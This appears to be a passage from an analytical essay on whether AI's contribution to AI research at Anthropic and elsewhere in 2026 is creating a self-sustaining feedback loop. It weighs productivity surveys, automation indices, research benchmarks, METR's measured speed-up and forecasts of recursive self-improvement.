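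Byrnes's proposed system is the main exception. If it needs as little computing power as he estimates, a large company could train it in minutes. Large experiments would then take little time and computing power, and neither bottleneck would slow research much until the system needed results from the outside world. On Cannell's highest estimate for brain-like AI, training could still take months. Both men describe reinforcement learning modelled on the brain, but they disagree about how much computing power it needs.

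## How strong the feedback loop is in 2026

By 2026, AI companies were publishing figures on how much their own systems contribute to AI research. These figures measure three different things: the share of code or tasks that AI handles, how much more researchers get done with AI than without it, and how much faster the resulting models improve. AI could write nearly all of a company's code while its models improved only slightly faster than before, so a large share of the work is weak evidence about takeoff.

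### How strong the loop would have to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues try to calculate whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating. In what they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same chips, and more capable AI helps find the next improvement in algorithms. Acceleration is "self-sustaining" if progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. This could happen before AI does all the research, and full automation wouldn't guarantee it.

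Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

$$R\times s\times m>1.$$

R, the return to research that Eth and Davidson estimated, is the number of times algorithms double in efficiency when research effort doubles. Research effort here combines human work, AI work and experiments. The factor s measures how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, and m measures how much capability rises as algorithms become more efficient.

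Cunningham and colleagues set R at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. From Epoch AI's data they estimate m at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition then holds if s is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Gaining one point on the index requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, which take about 15% more research effort to find. The loop sustains itself if each one-point gain provides that extra effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

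No study measures s directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from a survey. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff thought AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread evenly over those points is 9% a point, which is below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon, since the gain per point is probably rising.

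An average over 16 points could hide such a rise. If staff had become only 1.2 times as productive over the first eight points, the other eight would have brought 16% each, just above the threshold. But 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and they note that labour is only one input to research. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If spending shares show how much each input matters, making labour four times as productive raises total research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is only 3% a point.

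The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and each one gives a different R. The table applies their formula to these estimates, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 42% |
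| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 13% |
| 10 times | All of training, newer estimate | 7% |

A gain of 9% per point would already be enough under the highest estimate, but a gain of 3% would fall short in every row. It therefore seems more likely than not that the loop is still too weak, but this conclusion depends on figures that the companies could measure much better than outsiders.

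The least certain input is s. The amount companies spend on running AI for their own research is also uncertain, because there are almost no public data on it. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this use of computing power is now a large part of research effort, that effort is growing faster than threefold a year, so R is lower and the threshold is higher. The value of m is better supported, but it depends on the assumption that new algorithms work equally well at every scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found that they do not.

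The loop could also accelerate only some abilities. AI is likely to help most where people can check results easily, such as making code run faster. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that each take 50 days. If AI makes one of them ten times faster, the run falls from 100 days to 55, but no further improvement to that part can bring the run below 50 days. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI starts improving the other part too. They think self-sustaining acceleration in narrow, easily checked abilities is more likely in the near term than acceleration across the whole economy.

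### The share of work that AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure is based on lines of code, so a routine test counts as much as a new training method of the same length.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a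 person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic produced these numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels of AI contribution. Anthropic therefore chose the records for a study of its own product, and that product did the rating. That doesn't make the rise from 1% to 26% implausible, but much of the work is close to the line between "collaborates" and "leads", so a small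 change in where the raters draw that line could change the index substantially.

If AI does 80% of the coding, programmers might produce five times as much code, since they have to write only a fifth of it themselves. Progress will not necessarily be five times faster, because a laboratory may also have to review and test each proposed improvement to its models.

| Step | Improvements a week without AI | Improvements a week with AI |
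|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 10 | 50 |
| Reviewing the code | 15 | 15 |
| Testing it on the available chips | 12 | 12 |
| All three steps | 10 | 12 |

Coding is the slowest step, so the laboratory can finish only ten improvements a week. When coding becomes five times faster, testing becomes the slowest step and the laboratory finishes 12 a week, a gain of 20%. If it then bought enough chips to test 40 a week, it would finish only 15, because reviewers could not keep up. To finish 50, it would have to speed up all the remaining steps.

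Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already experienced it. As staff produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, so the company now has Claude check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Companies can remove some bottlenecks with AI, so the table's 20% is not a permanent limit, though a shortage of chips is harder to fix.

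### How much faster researchers work

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this figure "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff. They estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. But the estimates left out work that nobody would have done without AI. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of recurring errors, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

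People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. A 2025 experiment by METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR had already pointed Anthropic to its research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the company's February 2026 Risk Report. By October, some staff who answered informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat put their speed-up as high as 12 times, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

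Even if these answers were accurate, they would describe only the people who chose to vote and the tasks they had in mind. A twelvefold gain spread over 20 index points would be 13% a point, close to the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, the gain would be about 4% a point.

### Tests of research by AI

Experiments that give AI a research task and score the result avoid the problem of self-reports. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so real training runs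 have not become 52 times faster. The test does show rapid improvement at a task with a fixed goal and quick feedback.

In a more open-ended test, Anthropic asked AI agents to study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

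Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude models only the earlier part of each session, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, acting as judge, could see how the session turned out. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite this result as evidence for acceleration. The models are improving at this kind of judgement, but the test does not show that they are better at it than people, because the researchers deliberately picked moments when the person chose badly. In 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

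METR measured how much agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, as they spend more money on the problem. Human contributors had already made the training much faster, and each further 1% of speed-up cost roughly $2,500 when people did the work. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues regard this as a sign that agents quickly use up the easy improvements. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general. Still, it suggests a limit that Anthropic's tests could miss. A model can beat a person who spends eight hours on fresh code and still be unable to improve code that experts have refined for much longer.

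### How much faster progress is

In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI assistance was making its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI was doubling its speed (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). METR reviewed Anthropic's unredacted report with access to other internal data. It agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

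The best evidence on how much progress has sped up comes from a longer investigation that METR published on the same day, 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's training data, computing power and results from unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

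Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research and development, although it considered that percentage highly uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Staff still used the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw signs that the work AI does on its own could soon matter more.

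This speed-up is far below the fourfold and twelvefold gains that staff reported, as expected if labour is only part of research. If labour counts for a third, a fourfold gain in labour productivity would increase research effort 1.6-fold, which is close to this speed-up. The match is partly luck, because both numbers are rough, but it shows that the surveys and METR's measurement can be consistent.

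Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it would for an ordinary scientific result.

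The measurement has other limits. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress in other kinds of work. Progress before October 2025 might also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional. Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. That would help explain why Epoch AI's index, which covers released models, kept rising at about its old rate.

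A doubling of the pace is consistent with the calculation that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose AI doubles the pace of progress in algorithms and then stops getting more useful, while all other inputs stay fixed. If R is 1, the pace falls back to its old level by the time algorithms have doubled in efficiency, because ideas have become harder to find. For the acceleration to last, AI has to become more useful quickly enough to offset this, or companies have to keep adding people and chips. Anthropic was adding both, so we can't tell from METR's figure what the loop would do without those additions.

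### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Recent progress has been faster than some well-informed people expected. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to thezvi. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Anthropic's index doesn't measure effective compute, so the November result doesn't settle those forecasts, but it should make a threefold acceleration seem more likely.

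In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. In *When AI builds itself*, Clark and Marina Favaro consider a stall in progress unlikely. They expect AI to do more and more of the work while people continue to choose research directions and judge the results, and they consider full recursive self-improvement a plausible further step. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

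The boldest forecast comes from thezvi, who writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The forecast relies partly on METR, which found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot compare it with the NanoGPT result, where returns did diminish quickly. One year of faster progress is also too short a record to extrapolate with much confidence. Ord showed that the early part of an explosion can look the same as growth that later settles at a new, faster rate.

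Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling the number of researchers made little difference without more chips, a shortage of chips would soon limit the gains from AI labour too.
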